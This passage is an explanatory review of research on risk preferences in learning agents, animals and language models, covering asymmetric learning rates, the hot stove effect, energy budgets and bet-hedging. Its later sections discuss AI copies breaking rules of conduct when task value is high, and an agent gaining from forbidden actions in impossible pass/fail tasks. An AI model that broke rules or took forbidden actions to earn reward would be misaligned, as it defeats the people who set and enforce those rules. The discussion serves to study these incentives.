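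These results show that an agent can learn an attitude to novelty from a few examples and apply it to something new. But the tasks were tiny, and the 20 networks supplied a ready-made signal of unfamiliarity. An ordinary agent would have to develop such a signal during training, and it might not.

### Learning more from good or bad surprises

An agent can also become cautious or bold through the way it updates its estimates. In a common model of learning, the agent keeps an estimate V of what an option pays. After receiving a reward r, it computes the surprise, δ = r − V, and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward:

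V ← V + α⁺δ if δ is positive

V ← V + α⁻δ if δ is negative

The learning rates α⁺ and α⁻ lie between 0 and 1. When they are equal, the agent weighs good and bad surprises alike.

Suppose an agent repeatedly tries an option that pays 1 or 0 with equal odds. With α⁺ = 0.1 and α⁻ = 0.3, the upward and downward updates to its estimate V balance when 0.1 × (1 − V) = 0.3 × V, so the estimate fluctuates around 0.25. The agent therefore prefers a sure 0.3, even though the option pays 0.5 on average. If the two rates are swapped, the estimate fluctuates around 0.75 and the agent turns down a sure 0.7. An observer would call the first agent risk-averse and the second risk-seeking, but both choose the option with the higher estimate.

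Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, simulated how these two rates evolve. Each agent inherited an α⁺, an α⁻ and a third number that set how consistently it chose the option with the higher estimate. Starting with estimates of zero, it made 500 choices between a risky option and a safer one whose payoffs varied less. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which inherited their three numbers with small random changes.

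The main simulations covered 70 tasks, each with its own population of 10,000 agents evolving for 5,000 generations. The safer option yielded 20 points more on average in half of the tasks, and the risky option did in the other half. When the safer option was better on average, α⁻ evolved to be higher than α⁺, with averages between 0.63 and 0.93. When the risky option was better, the order reversed in all but three tasks, and α⁻ usually fell below 0.25.

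In the three exceptions, the risky option averaged 30, 40 or 50 points, the safer one averaged 20 points less, and the payoffs of both varied relatively little. Homma and Takezawa suggest that a high α⁺ might be a disadvantage in tasks like these because an agent that happens to try the safer option first raises its estimate of that option well above zero, while its estimate of the untried risky option stays at zero. The agent may then stick with the safer option and never learn that the risky one is better. Homma and Takezawa have not confirmed this explanation quantitatively.

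### One risky task can reverse the order

Animals and trained agents rarely face a single task. Homma and Takezawa therefore ran simulations in which each agent faced four separate tasks in its lifetime, making 500 choices in each with the same inherited learning rates. The number of tasks that rewarded risk-taking ranged from zero to four. They ran 100 simulations for each of these numbers, drawing a different set of four tasks each time.

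When all four tasks rewarded caution, α⁻ stayed high. When at least one rewarded risk-taking, α⁺ evolved to be higher than α⁻ on average, even if the other three rewarded caution. The value of α⁺ varied a good deal between simulations, so the average doesn't describe every population.

One task had so much influence because the two kinds of task differ in difficulty. When the safer option is better, an agent finds it with almost any pair of learning rates, unless α⁻ is close to zero. Success at finding a better risky option depends heavily on α⁻, because an agent that reacts strongly to bad surprises soon gives that option up. In the first generation, which had random learning rates, agents picked the safer option about 38 per cent of the time in tasks where the risky one was better. Lowering α⁻ helped a lot in those tasks and did little harm in the others.

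Agents that had evolved with a mixture of tasks usually chose the better option, both in tasks that rewarded caution and in tasks that rewarded risk-taking. Their choices in the cautious tasks got slightly worse when three of the four tasks rewarded risk-taking. Homma and Takezawa also gave the evolved agents options with equal average payoffs but different spreads. When the averages were positive, most agents preferred the safer option, even though they learned more from good surprises. When the averages were negative, more of them gambled. People often show the same pattern, and prospect theory, a well-known account of human choice, describes it.

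A version with only one learning rate performed about as well and produced the same pattern of risk-taking. This weakens the case that the behaviour requires two rates. It also does not explain why agents that learn more from good news are often cautious.

### The hot stove effect

The hot stove effect, which Jerker Denrell and James March described in 2001, is one way learning rules produce caution. The name refers to a cat that sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold stoves too. An agent that stops trying an option after bad luck gets no further evidence about it, so it never corrects its low estimate.

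Suppose a safe option always pays 0, and a risky option pays 3 or −1 with equal odds, an average of 1. A risk-neutral learner tries the risky option once, then always chooses the option with the higher average so far. Half of all such learners get −1 on the first try, so they switch to the safe option and stay there, losing an average of 1 on every later step. The learners that get 3 try again, and their second result either lowers their average to 1 or leaves it at 3. After two rounds, the average estimate of the risky option across all learners is 0.5, half the true value. This learning rule leads at least half of the learners to avoid the risky option permanently, even though they are all risk-neutral.

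Homma and Takezawa cite Denrell's 2007 analysis of learners with a single learning rate. These learners came to choose the safe option when it was better, whatever their learning rate, but came to choose the risky option when it was better only at particular learning rates. A low α⁻ (the learning rate for worse-than-expected results) partly corrects this bias toward safety, because the agent does not give up on a risky option after one bad result. Optimistic updating can therefore correct for the pessimism that comes from avoiding disappointing options.

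A learner can underestimate an option even if it only samples the option less after poor results, rather than avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner that draws twice from an option with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two draws average above 0, it takes ten more; otherwise, it takes only one more. Its final estimate is −0.141 on average, and 58.7 per cent of such learners end with an estimate below 0.

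The bias arises because later evidence gets more weight after a good start than after a bad one. If the first two draws average +1, the ten further draws bring the estimate down to 1/6 on average, but if they average −1, the single further draw brings it only to −2/3 on average. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 5 makes the average error five times as large, −0.705. The learner therefore underestimates variable options most, so it appears to dislike risk. A learner that took more samples after a disappointing start would have the opposite bias. The bias shrinks as the number of samples grows.

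Bayesian learning only partly protects agents from undue pessimism. Denrell proved that Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average, even when they sample good-looking options more often. But if payoffs and prior both follow bell curves, most of these learners end up with an estimate below the prior average, while a minority end up above it by a larger margin. Many copies of a well-trained agent could therefore be mildly pessimistic about the same option even if each reasons correctly.

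Feedback about unchosen options would correct low estimates, because the agent would keep seeing the rewards of options it had rejected. Homma and Takezawa expect it would also weaken the evolutionary pressure for a low α⁻. Software agents sometimes get this feedback, for example by reading the results of other agents' attempts, but an agent working alone usually sees only the consequences of its own actions.

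### Do language models learn this way?

The choices of some language models fit the two-rate rule well. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, play slot machines in four imaginary casinos. Each casino had two machines that each won on either 25 or 75 per cent of plays, and the model visited each casino 24 times. Before every choice, it read a list of its earlier results.

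The learning rates that best explained the agent's choices averaged 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. Taken literally, these rates would make a machine that wins half the time seem to win about 90 per cent of the time. People playing the same game showed a weaker bias in the same direction.

The model gave more weight to evidence that supported its choice. It learned more from good news than from bad news about the machine it chose. When it was also shown what the other machine would have paid, it learned more from bad news about that machine. This bias disappeared for plays that the prompt described as another person's, but remained for the model's own.

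Schubert and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch to maximize total reward on the same kinds of task, with random payout rates. These agents earned more than Claude or the human players and showed the same biases. Ordinary meta-training can therefore produce asymmetric learning without training on human text, and the asymmetry may be useful in such tasks.

However, the fitted rates only describe choices, which a different process could have produced. An agent that has good evidence for a machine should stay with it after one loss, but fitting a simple learning rule to its choices may make this look like neglect of bad news. Homma and Takezawa mention research suggesting that fits of the two-rate rule can also reflect a tendency to repeat earlier choices. A higher α⁺ still evolved when they added this tendency to their simulations, but that does not establish what language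 models are doing.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, offer a rival account based on three later models, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds with two options. In one version, both options paid 25 per cent of the time, so neither was better. With the least random output settings, the models still picked the same option in at least 80 per cent of rounds in 90 to 97 per cent of games. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3 per cent of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent.

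Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a single, low learning rate and a tendency to almost always choose the option with the higher estimated value. On this account, the models respond weakly to both good and bad evidence, and an option's early lead becomes permanent. But the researchers didn't test a rule with two learning rates, and they acknowledge that their learning model left out any direct tendency to repeat choices. The models also had to answer with a single character, which left no room for reasoning. The experiment shows that these models seldom switched options after a loss, but it doesn't establish the reason.

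Asymmetric learning is also a poor predictor of how much risk a model will take. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 models a set of tests from psychology. In a slot-machine task, almost all of the seven best-known models learned far more from good outcomes than from bad ones. In another test, each pump of an imaginary balloon added to the reward, but the whole reward was lost if the balloon burst. Models either took no risks in this test or always risked everything. Llama 2 70B and its chat version earned similar scores from opposite extremes, so the training for conversation probably changed how much risk the model took.

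*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) reports a related bias, in which models valued outcomes relative to the alternatives available at the time. An agent might therefore later prefer a mediocre option it had met among poor ones to a good option it had met among excellent ones. The paper also reports preliminary signs of this bias in a model that had not been fine-tuned, so the bias may begin with learning to predict text.

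Newer models can reason at length before they act, which might prevent such errors. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the skill of choosing what evidence to collect from the skill of drawing conclusions from it. Players pressed four buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to name the one that favoured red. An ideal player would succeed in 67.8 per cent of games. People succeeded in about 61 per cent, roughly the same as the best models.

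Longer reasoning raised models' success by 10.9 percentage points through better conclusions, but by only 3.0 points through better choice of evidence. Every model was worse than people at choosing evidence. This matters for the hot stove effect, which comes from the evidence an agent fails to collect. The experiment didn't test the effect directly, though, since no button press carried a penalty. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes a similar problem, confirmation bias in the evidence models select when they explore to test a hypothesis.

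Some attitudes toward risk may come from text rather than from a learning rule. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports an experiment in which models read the abstract of a study of human gambling before deciding whether to accept lotteries. ChatGPT weighed losses about 1.8 times as heavily as gains after reading about people who strongly disliked losses, and almost equally after reading that people showed no significant dislike of them. Qwen shifted in the same direction but much less.

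This is a further reason to distrust tests that describe a gamble in words. It is less of a problem for Schubert and colleagues' small transformers, which were not trained on text. When the odds were stated and the prompt was not emotional, the reasoning models in *Sparks of Rationality* chose by average payoff, close to the neutral default. But in most real tasks the odds are not stated, so a model's attitude to risk depends more on how it collects and weighs evidence.

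### What a mixed set of training tasks should produce

If these mechanisms carry over to larger agents, the share of cautious tasks in a training set will poorly predict how cautious the agent becomes. In Homma and Takezawa's simulations, tasks that rewarded persistence after bad results tightly constrained the learning rule, while tasks that rewarded caution barely constrained it. A developer could therefore add many tasks in which the safe option is best and still get an agent that discounts bad results, because giving up early reduces reward in a minority of tasks.

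Such an agent might not look bold, because it could choose the safe option wherever that was rewarded in training and score well on every task that calls for caution. The difference would show in how many bad results it takes for the agent to change course. Suppose an agent estimates an option's value at +1, but the option now gives −1 every time. One bad result brings the estimate below zero if α⁻ = 0.8, but it takes four if α⁻ = 0.2.

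The top policy in Grau-Moya and colleagues' urn experiments could detect that something was new, but not what kind of new thing it was. If most novelties in its training had been useful and a few harmful, it would probably have learned to approach all novelty, including the harmful kind. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a top policy could also receive a description of the situation and learn different responses to different kinds of novelty. But it might then rely on familiar details and ignore the signal of unfamiliarity, which would make it useless in a truly new situation.

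Mixed tasks should also make the hot stove effect more likely when the agent sees only the results of its own choices. An agent might avoid a useful tool because it failed early on, and keep using a harmful one because it worked at first. A test that measured only the agent's average willingness to take risks could miss both errors.

All of these predictions assume tasks in which a bad result only lowers the agent's average result and the agent can try again. An agent that needs four bad results before it changes its behavior does well in such tasks, but badly if any one of the four can end its run.

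## When hunger, ruin and growth favour gambling or caution

Natural selection favours animals that leave many surviving descendants, but extra food doesn't always raise that number by the same amount. A few seeds can save a starving bird but make little difference to a well-fed one. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* describes a typical curve, in which the benefit of food climbs steeply while starvation threatens and then levels off. Where the curve flattens, losing three units of food harms an animal more than gaining three helps it, so a steady supply is better than a variable one with the same average. Where the curve steepens, the variable supply is better. Selection can therefore favour either caution or gambling, even when both give the same average payoff.

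### The energy-budget rule

Suppose a small bird can't feed at night and needs a certain amount of food by dusk to live until morning. It can spend the day at a place that always yields 9 units, or at one that yields 6 or 12 with equal chance. Both average 9 units, but the bird's chance of survival depends on how much it needs.

| Need by dusk | Sure 9 units | 6 or 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | survives | survives |
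| 8 | survives | survives half the time |
| 10 | starves | survives half the time |
| 13 | starves | starves |

The bird should take the sure option if it needs 8 units and gamble if it needs 10. The biologist David Stephens turned this reasoning into a general rule in 1981. If a bird's current reserves plus its expected gains by dusk exceed its need, it should choose the less variable option. If they fall short, it should choose the more variable one. In his model, reserves at dusk follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird needs R, so that

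chance of survival = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. When μ is above R, a larger σ lowers the chance of survival. When μ is below R, a larger σ raises it.

The rule grew out of experiments on the yellow-eyed junco, a songbird, published by Thomas Caraco and colleagues in 1980. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts that one feeder always offered the same medium number of seeds, while the other offered amounts that varied around that number. Juncos with energy to spare preferred the steady feeder, and juncos running short preferred the variable one.

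*The two faces of risk* treats variation and danger as two separate kinds of risk. A bird that needs 10 units accepts more variation to reduce its danger. It chooses the feeder most likely to keep it alive, though this might look like gambling to someone who saw only the choice.

In the first and last rows of the table, the choice makes no difference. *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) bases a "gradual" version of the rule on this. Suppose a bird needs 1 unit to survive the day, and the variable option has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the bird expects to end the day with 1.1 units, the steady option guarantees survival, while the variable one gives it about a 62 per cent chance. At an expected 1.5 units the variable option gives about 94 per cent, and at 2.3 units it is almost perfectly safe. Selection for caution is therefore strong just above the threshold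 and very weak far above it.

### A mixed record in tests

The rule has predicted animals' behaviour poorly. A 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden gathered 35 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets. Houston and Rosenström (2023) report in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that only 10 of these found the predicted switch between caution and gambling. They add that the experimenters' predictions may sometimes have been wrong, because animals evolved to expect a more complicated environment than a laboratory.

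Kacelnik and El Mouden favour a theory that traces caution to memory instead. Animals remember large amounts less precisely than small ones. After an animal has found 3 and 7 units equally often, its memories cluster most tightly around 3, so if it goes by the amount it remembers most often, it will prefer a sure 5. Lim and colleagues object that the same animal would also prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 4 or 8, which averages 6, and that selection should remove a habit that yields less on average. They count only 8 of the 35 studies in favour of this theory. Houston and Rosenström also list experiments in which pigeons, rats, macaques and other animals preferred the variable option in the set-up where the theory always predicts caution.

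Some of the energy-budget rule's failures have plausible explanations. The negative results tend to come from larger species, as Lim and colleagues note, and a large animal can miss a day's food without dying. They also cite a 2000 meta-analysis in which Sharoni Shafir treated risk sensitivity as a matter of degree. Shafir found that the direction of animals' preferences fitted the rule, while the strength depended on how variable the food was relative to its average. A gradual version of the rule can accommodate more of the failures because it allows almost any behaviour far from the threshold, but this makes it hard to refute unless experimenters know how close their animals are to starvation.

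The order of choices is harder to explain with the rule. A bird that gambles and loses is even further behind, so under the rule it should never leave the variable option after a loss. Yet Houston and Rosenström report that monkeys and people often stay with an option after a win and leave it after a loss. This looks more like learning which option is better, and less like calculating the chances of surviving until morning.

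More recent studies are also mixed. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, lizards that could forage every day preferred the constant food option, while those that had gone 48 hours without food chose the variable one more often. The researchers did not measure the lizards' energy budgets directly. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky patches when the next patch was close, but spent equal time in risky and standard patches when travel took longer. This shift was in the predicted direction, but the rats did not come to prefer the risky patches. A meta-analysis announced in DTU Aqua's *Poor diets spur risky choices* (2020) found that poor nutrition promotes high-risk behaviour, but it used "risk" to mean danger, so it doesn't settle whether hungry animals prefer variable food.

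Small changes in procedure can also alter an animal's preferences. Houston and Rosenström describe gorillas and orangutans that had no preference for or against gambling when a single cup might hide a reward, but preferred to gamble when the reward was under one of several cups with the same odds. Rhesus macaques have often gambled in laboratory tasks but were cautious when foraging in a large enclosure. The rule's arithmetic is correct under its assumptions, but an animal's hunger alone poorly predicts its choices.

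### Why hungry animals may still play safe

Stephens's model has a single deadline, and starvation is the only cause of death. Relaxing these assumptions can reverse its prediction. A bird may starve during the day as well as at night. If its reserves are dangerously low in the morning, a bad gamble could kill it before it can recover, so it may do better to forage steadily at first and gamble only as dusk approaches. The need to survive a series of days also favours caution, because a bird that barely lives through tonight starts tomorrow with low reserves.

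Reproduction adds a second threshold. Suppose a bird needs 8 units to survive and 10 to breed as well. Survival alone is worth 5 points, and survival with breeding is worth 7. A sure 9 units is worth 5 points. An even chance of 8 or 10 is worth 6, because the bird always survives and breeds half the time. An even chance of 6 or 12 is worth only 3.5, because the bird starves half the time. The moderate gamble is best. Houston and Rosenström report that Hurly used this kind of model in 2003 to explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred an option with intermediate variance.

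The risk of dying from something other than starvation can make gambling more attractive to an animal trying to gather enough food to breed, because it may not live long enough to gather the food slowly. This can happen even if that risk is the same for every option. If the animal only has to avoid starvation, a risk that is the same for every option doesn't change its best choice.

A variable environment does not automatically favour gambling either. Researchers have argued that chimpanzees should like variable rewards because their food in the wild is uncertain, and that lemurs should dislike them because Madagascar is unpredictable. Houston and Rosenström are unconvinced by this reasoning, since an animal can also cope with uncertainty by hoarding food or using less energy. For the same reason, training an agent in highly random environments need not make it like risk. Whether it does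 depends on how the outcomes determine its reward.

### Growth when a lineage shares its luck

Even when every extra offspring counts equally, variation can do harm over generations, because population growth compounds. Suppose good and bad generations are equally likely, and a good one multiplies a lineage by 1.5 while a bad one multiplies it by 0.6. One of each multiplies the lineage by 0.9. The geometric mean, √(1.5 × 0.6), is about 0.95, so the lineage typically shrinks by about 5 per cent per generation, even though the arithmetic mean is 1.05. After 50 good and 50 bad generations, about half of one per cent of it is left.

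The arithmetic mean is still correct as an average over all possible histories. After 100 generations, the average lineage is about 131 times its original size. But the average is this high because of a few extremely lucky histories. A lineage has only about a 14 per cent chance of getting the 56 good generations it needs to avoid shrinking.

This assumes that all members of the lineage have the same luck, as they might if a drought hit them all. If each member's luck is independent, about half of a large lineage does well in every generation, and the lineage grows by 5 per cent each time. The same gamble can therefore ruin one lineage and make another grow, even though individuals in both face the same odds.

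A lineage whose members share the same luck can protect itself by bet-hedging, which means giving up some average success to reduce variation between generations. One way to do this is for members to behave differently from each other. Suppose a member that plays safe exactly replaces itself. If a quarter of each generation gambles and the rest play safe, the lineage multiplies by 1.125 in good generations and 0.9 in bad ones. Its geometric mean is about 1.006, so it grows slowly, while a lineage of only gamblers shrinks and a lineage of only cautious members stays the same size.

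Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo developed a stark version of this argument in 2011. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and it is the same one for everybody. Members that chose it leave m offspring, and the rest leave none. If action A succeeds in 80 per cent of generations and a share f of the lineage takes it, the long-run growth rate is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 0.8. The best lineage thus matches its behaviour to the odds, a pattern that psychologists call probability matching. Its members succeed only 68 per cent of the time, whereas an individual that always took A would succeed 80 per cent of the time. But a lineage whose members all took A would die out the first time B succeeded.

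### The growth argument applied to artificial agents

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) applied this model to copies of an AI agent. Each copy can complete its assigned task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. For instance, an assistant might have to choose between sending a document and withholding it. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took it reproduce and the others disappear. The best lineage again takes each action in proportion to how often it is rewarded in that situation. If people never reward sending a certain kind of document, no copy should send it.

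In the paper's model, the fastest-growing policy in a sandbox that rewards only task completion is to complete the task every time. If agents with that policy move to a world that sometimes rewards good conduct instead, the first such occasion eliminates every copy. In one example, the world rewards good conduct in 61 per cent of generations, so the task-only lineage lasts 1.6 generations on average. An agent's success in the sandbox is therefore no guide to whether it will survive elsewhere. A lineage that always chooses good conduct likewise dies out the first time the world rewards the task.

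A second policy gives fixed weights to the value of the task and the importance of the rule. It avoids immediate extinction, but a valuable enough task can outweigh the rule. In the illustration, the best such policy breaks one rule more often than not once the task's value passes 3.4, even though people never reward breaking it. Task values in the original environment never exceeded 3, so the failure appears only on tasks more valuable than any the policy encountered there.

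An agent following a third policy counts how often each action has earned a reward in each situation, much as an ideal predictor estimates the bias of a coin. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards. Later training in a sandbox can undo it. If the agent has met a situation 100 times and people rewarded it for following the rule every time, most copies will break the rule after about 100 contrary experiences. But an evaluator who checks one copy after each contrary experience will more likely than not have seen a violation by the 12th. With 1,000 earlier experiences, the numbers rise to 1,000 and 37. An agent that gives recent experience much more weight loses most of this protection. If each new experience moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest result, seven sandbox experiences are enough to reverse even the deepest socialization.

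This matters most when one violation brings ruin, for example because a regulator shuts down every copy. Suppose a designer gives 100 copies a starting belief equivalent to 10,000 observations in favour of the rule. Over 139 encounters, the chance that none of them breaks the rule is only 25 per cent. Among the policies in the paper, only an absolute prohibition is certain to avoid this ruin. But if the designer is mistaken and people reward the forbidden action 5 per cent of the time, the original selection rule eliminates the lineage that follows the prohibition after 20 encounters on average.

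These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the lineage is so large that chance never distorts the share of copies taking each action, and that agents can't ask for clarification or tamper with the process that judges them. It also assumes that copies that choose wrongly leave no offspring. In the 80/20 example, if copies that wrongly choose the task still leave a tenth of the usual offspring, the best share choosing the task rises from 80 to about 89 per cent. If they leave a fifth, every copy should choose the task, so even a penalty that removes 80 per cent of their offspring doesn't keep any rule-following in the lineage.

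The assumption of shared luck matters in the same way. If all copies have the same outcome in only half of generations, the best proportion of copies choosing the task is 88 per cent. It rises to 97 per cent if they have the same outcome in one generation in ten, and to 100 per cent if their outcomes are fully independent.

### Whether a training run shares its luck

Brennan and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection already happens when a training loop keeps the copies that earned reward and drops the others. Most reinforcement learning instead adjusts a single set of weights using the rewards from a batch of attempts. Those rewards add up rather than multiply, and a batch in which every attempt fails does not eliminate the policy. This suggests that an ordinary training run treats risk as if it were independent, favouring whatever does best on average, with no built-in pressure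 to hedge.

The paper's experiments with tiny neural networks support this inference. Networks that learned to predict which action would earn a reward came close to matching the odds, provided they kept training on their whole history. Other networks had the same information but learned by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that makes rewarded actions more likely. These moved towards always taking whichever action succeeded more often. The REINFORCE networks obeyed the rules that people always enforced, at least within the range of tasks they had trained on. When the task's value rose to twice the highest value in training, they broke such a rule with probability 0.69 to 0.83, compared with 0.09 for the network that predicted rewards from its full history. Whether language models behave similarly remains untested.

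Averaging can favour ruinous strategies even within a single task if gains compound. Suppose a trading agent starts each episode with one coin and can stake any part of its fund on each of 100 bets. Each bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Staking everything every time gives the highest average final wealth, about 131 coins, so a training method that estimated this average accurately would favour it. Yet the agent would end about 86 per cent of episodes with less than one coin. Rewarding the logarithm of final wealth would instead favour staking a quarter of the fund each time. These results come from calculation, not from experiments with trained agents.

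Shared risk is easier to find after training. A developer may release thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weights, and withdraw them all after one causes serious harm. But selection among versions probably exerts much less consistent pressure than selection over thousands of animal generations, because developers release relatively few versions and deliberately choose what to change between them.

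### A pass mark as the need at dusk

Many training tasks give a reward of 1 for reaching a pass mark and 0 for falling short. The forager's survival at dusk depends on a threshold in the same way. If an agent needs 10 points, a method that reliably scores 9 earns nothing, while one that scores 6 or 12 with equal chance earns 0.5 on average. With a pass mark of 8, the reliable method earns 1 and the variable one still earns 0.5. An agent trained on average reward should therefore take chances with its score when it expects to fail and protect its score when it expects to pass, even though it is neutral about risk in the reward itself.

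This too is an inference. Brennan and colleagues use all-or-nothing rewards, but their agents never choose between a steady and a variable score, so their model doesn't test it. Some evidence comes from *Sex differences in risk sensitivity under positive and negative budgets*, in which people chose between fixed and variable numbers of points in a computer task modelled on an energy budget. Men gambled when the budget was negative and played safe when it was positive, but women did not gamble when it was negative. So a threshold can encourage risk-taking in some people but not in everyone.

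Partial credit should weaken the effect, because a score of 9 would then be worth more than a score of 6. Carrying the consequences of one task into the next should also weaken it, just as a bird is more careful today if it must also survive tomorrow. When a training episode ends at the pass mark, the agent never faces the consequences of damage it did on the way, unless the reward includes a penalty for it. The incentive is most one-sided in an impossible task, where every permitted action earns 0 and a forbidden one with even a 1 per cent chance of passing has a higher average reward.

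## When predators and new dangers favour timid or bold animals

The energy-budget rule concerns the risk of starving. Predators can kill even a well-fed animal, and an animal's behaviour partly determines how often it meets them. Biologists therefore expected bold animals to get more food and mates but also to fall prey more often. Field experiments have found this higher predation in some species. Across species, however, bold animals do not generally die younger. Experience can also make the same animal more or less cautious.

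### Selection by predators in the wild

To measure how boldness affects an animal's risk of being eaten, researchers have to test animals first and later find out which ones predators ate. Hulthén, Chapman and colleagues (2017) did this with roach, a common freshwater fish, in *A predation cost to bold fish in the wild*. They caught 460 roach in a shallow Swedish lake and put each one in a closed box inside an unfamiliar tank. After half an hour, they opened the door and timed how long the fish took to come out. A fish that left at once scored 1 for boldness, and a fish still inside after 20 minutes scored 0. The researchers then gave every fish an electronic tag and returned it to the lake. Cormorants cough up such tags at their roost, so the researchers scanned the ground there to identify fish the birds had eaten.

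The scans found 35 tags, and bolder fish were more likely to be among the dead. If boldness made no difference, a relationship this strong would turn up by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Fish size had no detectable effect. The study shows that boldness carried a risk, but not whether it was harmful or beneficial overall, because it covered deaths from one kind of predator and did not measure whether bold fish ate better or escaped other dangers.

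Lapiedra, Schoener and colleagues (2018), in *Predator-driven natural selection on risk-taking behavior in anole lizards*, went further by controlling where the predators were. They studied brown anoles, small lizards that feed mainly on the ground. For five minutes, each anole sat in a wooden refuge and watched a live curly-tailed lizard, a larger species that hunts anoles on the ground. After removing the predator, the researchers timed how long the anole took to put its head out, and how long it then stayed exposed on the ground before it climbed a perch or hid under rocks.

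They released 274 of these anoles on eight small islands in the Bahamas that had no lizard predators. A week later, they added curly-tailed lizards to four randomly chosen islands, and after four months they checked which anoles were still alive.

On the islands without predators, females that had started exploring sooner were more likely to survive. How soon they started explained 13.9 per cent of the variation in female deaths, compared with 19.1 per cent for hind-leg length. On the islands with predators, females that had spent less time exposed on the ground survived better, while how soon they started exploring made no detectable difference. Time on the ground explained 22.5 per cent of the variation in female deaths there, compared with 9.8 per cent for body size. Neither behaviour predicted survival in males.

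The predators selected against one particular kind of exposure and had no detectable effect on how readily females explored. A single boldness score combining the two measures could have hidden this difference. The experiment measured survival within one generation, so it does not show that the populations would evolve, which depends on how far young anoles inherit their parents' behaviour. Anoles on the predator islands perched more than twice as high as those on the other islands, but some of them may have changed their habits after the predators arrived.

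The favoured type can also change from year to year. Biologists in the Netherlands caught wild great tits, kept them overnight and let each one into an unfamiliar room with five artificial trees. They scored each bird's exploration by counting its hops and flights in the first two minutes. The score predicted which adults survived to the next year, but whether high or low scorers survived better changed between years and was always opposite in males and females. The reversals coincided with changes in the beech nut crop, which affects how much the birds have to compete.

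Breeding success also varied from year to year. In one year, pairs of two fast or two slow explorers had the most offspring that survived to breed, but in two other years, birds with intermediate scores did best. A few years of data can't prove that the beech crop caused these changes, but such reversals would help explain why fast and slow explorers both persist in one population.

### Boldness and survival across species

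In *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä tested whether boldness usually shortens lives by combining 125 correlations from 24 species. They counted boldness, activity, exploration and aggression as risky behaviour. Most earlier studies had mixed up lasting differences between animals with day-to-day changes in the same animal. The theory concerns only the lasting differences, so the researchers obtained the original data from 27 studies and separated the two statistically.

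| Setting | Average correlation of risky behaviour with survival | 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| Wild | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| Laboratory | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Theory predicts that risky animals die younger, which would appear as a negative correlation between risk-taking and survival. Across all the studies there was no clear relationship. Risky animals lived slightly longer in the wild, while in the laboratory the correlation was close to zero. These results come from a preprint by Moiron and colleagues, who attributed 4.4 per cent of the variation in survival to behaviour. In the published version, they revised that share to 5.8 per cent and reported the same difference between wild and captive animals.

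The difference could come from the species studied, since nearly all the wild data came from birds and small mammals and nearly all the laboratory data from invertebrates, though the evolutionary relationships between species explained little of the variation in the results. Bold animals are also easier to find again, which could make them seem to live longer, though the researchers had left out data sets with this problem. They think the most likely explanation is that boldness helps wild animals get food, and that well-fed animals survive better. Laboratory animals are all fed and never meet predators, so being bold neither helps them eat nor puts them in danger.

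This explanation is plausible, but the two intervals in the table overlap a lot, so the evidence that wild and captive animals differ is weaker than the evidence for a small positive correlation in the wild. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a strong, healthy animal may be able to take more risks safely.

The results are compatible with the study of roach, because cormorants can catch more of the bold fish even if those fish are less likely to die from other causes. Mathot, Arteaga-Torres and Wijmenga (2022), in *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees*, suggest that such effects may cancel out. They measured how soon wild chickadees went back to feeding after a disturbance. Individual birds differed consistently over several months, but the differences did not predict which birds survived the year.

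An experiment with voles is closer to the laboratory results. According to *Fitness, risk taking, and spatial behavior covary with boldness*, bold and timid voles survived equally well in outdoor enclosures that kept out ground predators. The paper mentions the mild conditions as a possible reason. A test in a safe enclosure is therefore weak evidence of how much boldness would endanger an animal outside it.

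### How bad experiences become general wariness

Natural selection changes the mix of bold and timid animals over generations, but an animal can also become more cautious during its own life. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026) cites a 2015 experiment by Ferrari and colleagues on young coral reef fish with no experience of predators. Fish exposed to predator cues in captivity survived better after release into the wild. Such early exposure makes young fish wary of new things in general, which could protect them from predators they have never met. However, it might also change how active the fish are or how much they hide, so better survival alone does not prove that wariness was responsible.

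Dorfman and colleagues use a model based on the mammalian brain to explain how a few bad experiences could produce such broad caution. When an animal meets something unfamiliar, its brain compares the new thing with its memories. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, holds a kind of map on which similar experiences lie close together. The amygdala, which is important for fear, links painful experiences to whatever came before them.

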